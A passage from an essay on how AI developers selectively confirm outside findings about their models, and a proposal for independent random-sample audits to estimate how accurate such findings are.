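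The other confirmations did the developers little harm or helped them. Weiss had already published the soul document when Askell confirmed it. Altman's figure was about a ninth of the widely quoted estimate. Anthropic's post-mortem was embarrassing, but three bugs looked better than the deliberate reductions that some users suspected. These motives do not make the statements false, but they suggest that developers would be less likely to quickly confirm an equally accurate but more damaging finding, such as proof that a company had trained on pirated books.

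Developers' silence is hard to interpret. Researchers asked four providers about suspected endpoint changes, and none confirmed or denied them, so those findings would not appear in a list of confirmed and disputed cases. Wrong findings can also be missing from such a list because developers didn't take them seriously enough to answer.

Tests on systems with known answers avoid this problem. The six open-weight models show how accurate the width measurement is, whatever OpenAI chooses to confirm, although six models are too few for a precise error rate. For findings about closed systems, a developer could agree in advance to check a random sample and publish the results, including the unfavourable ones. If 24 of 30 sampled findings were right, the estimated success rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 92%. Someone other than the developer would have to draw the sample, and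 ideally an embedded evaluator would check the developer's answers against its records.
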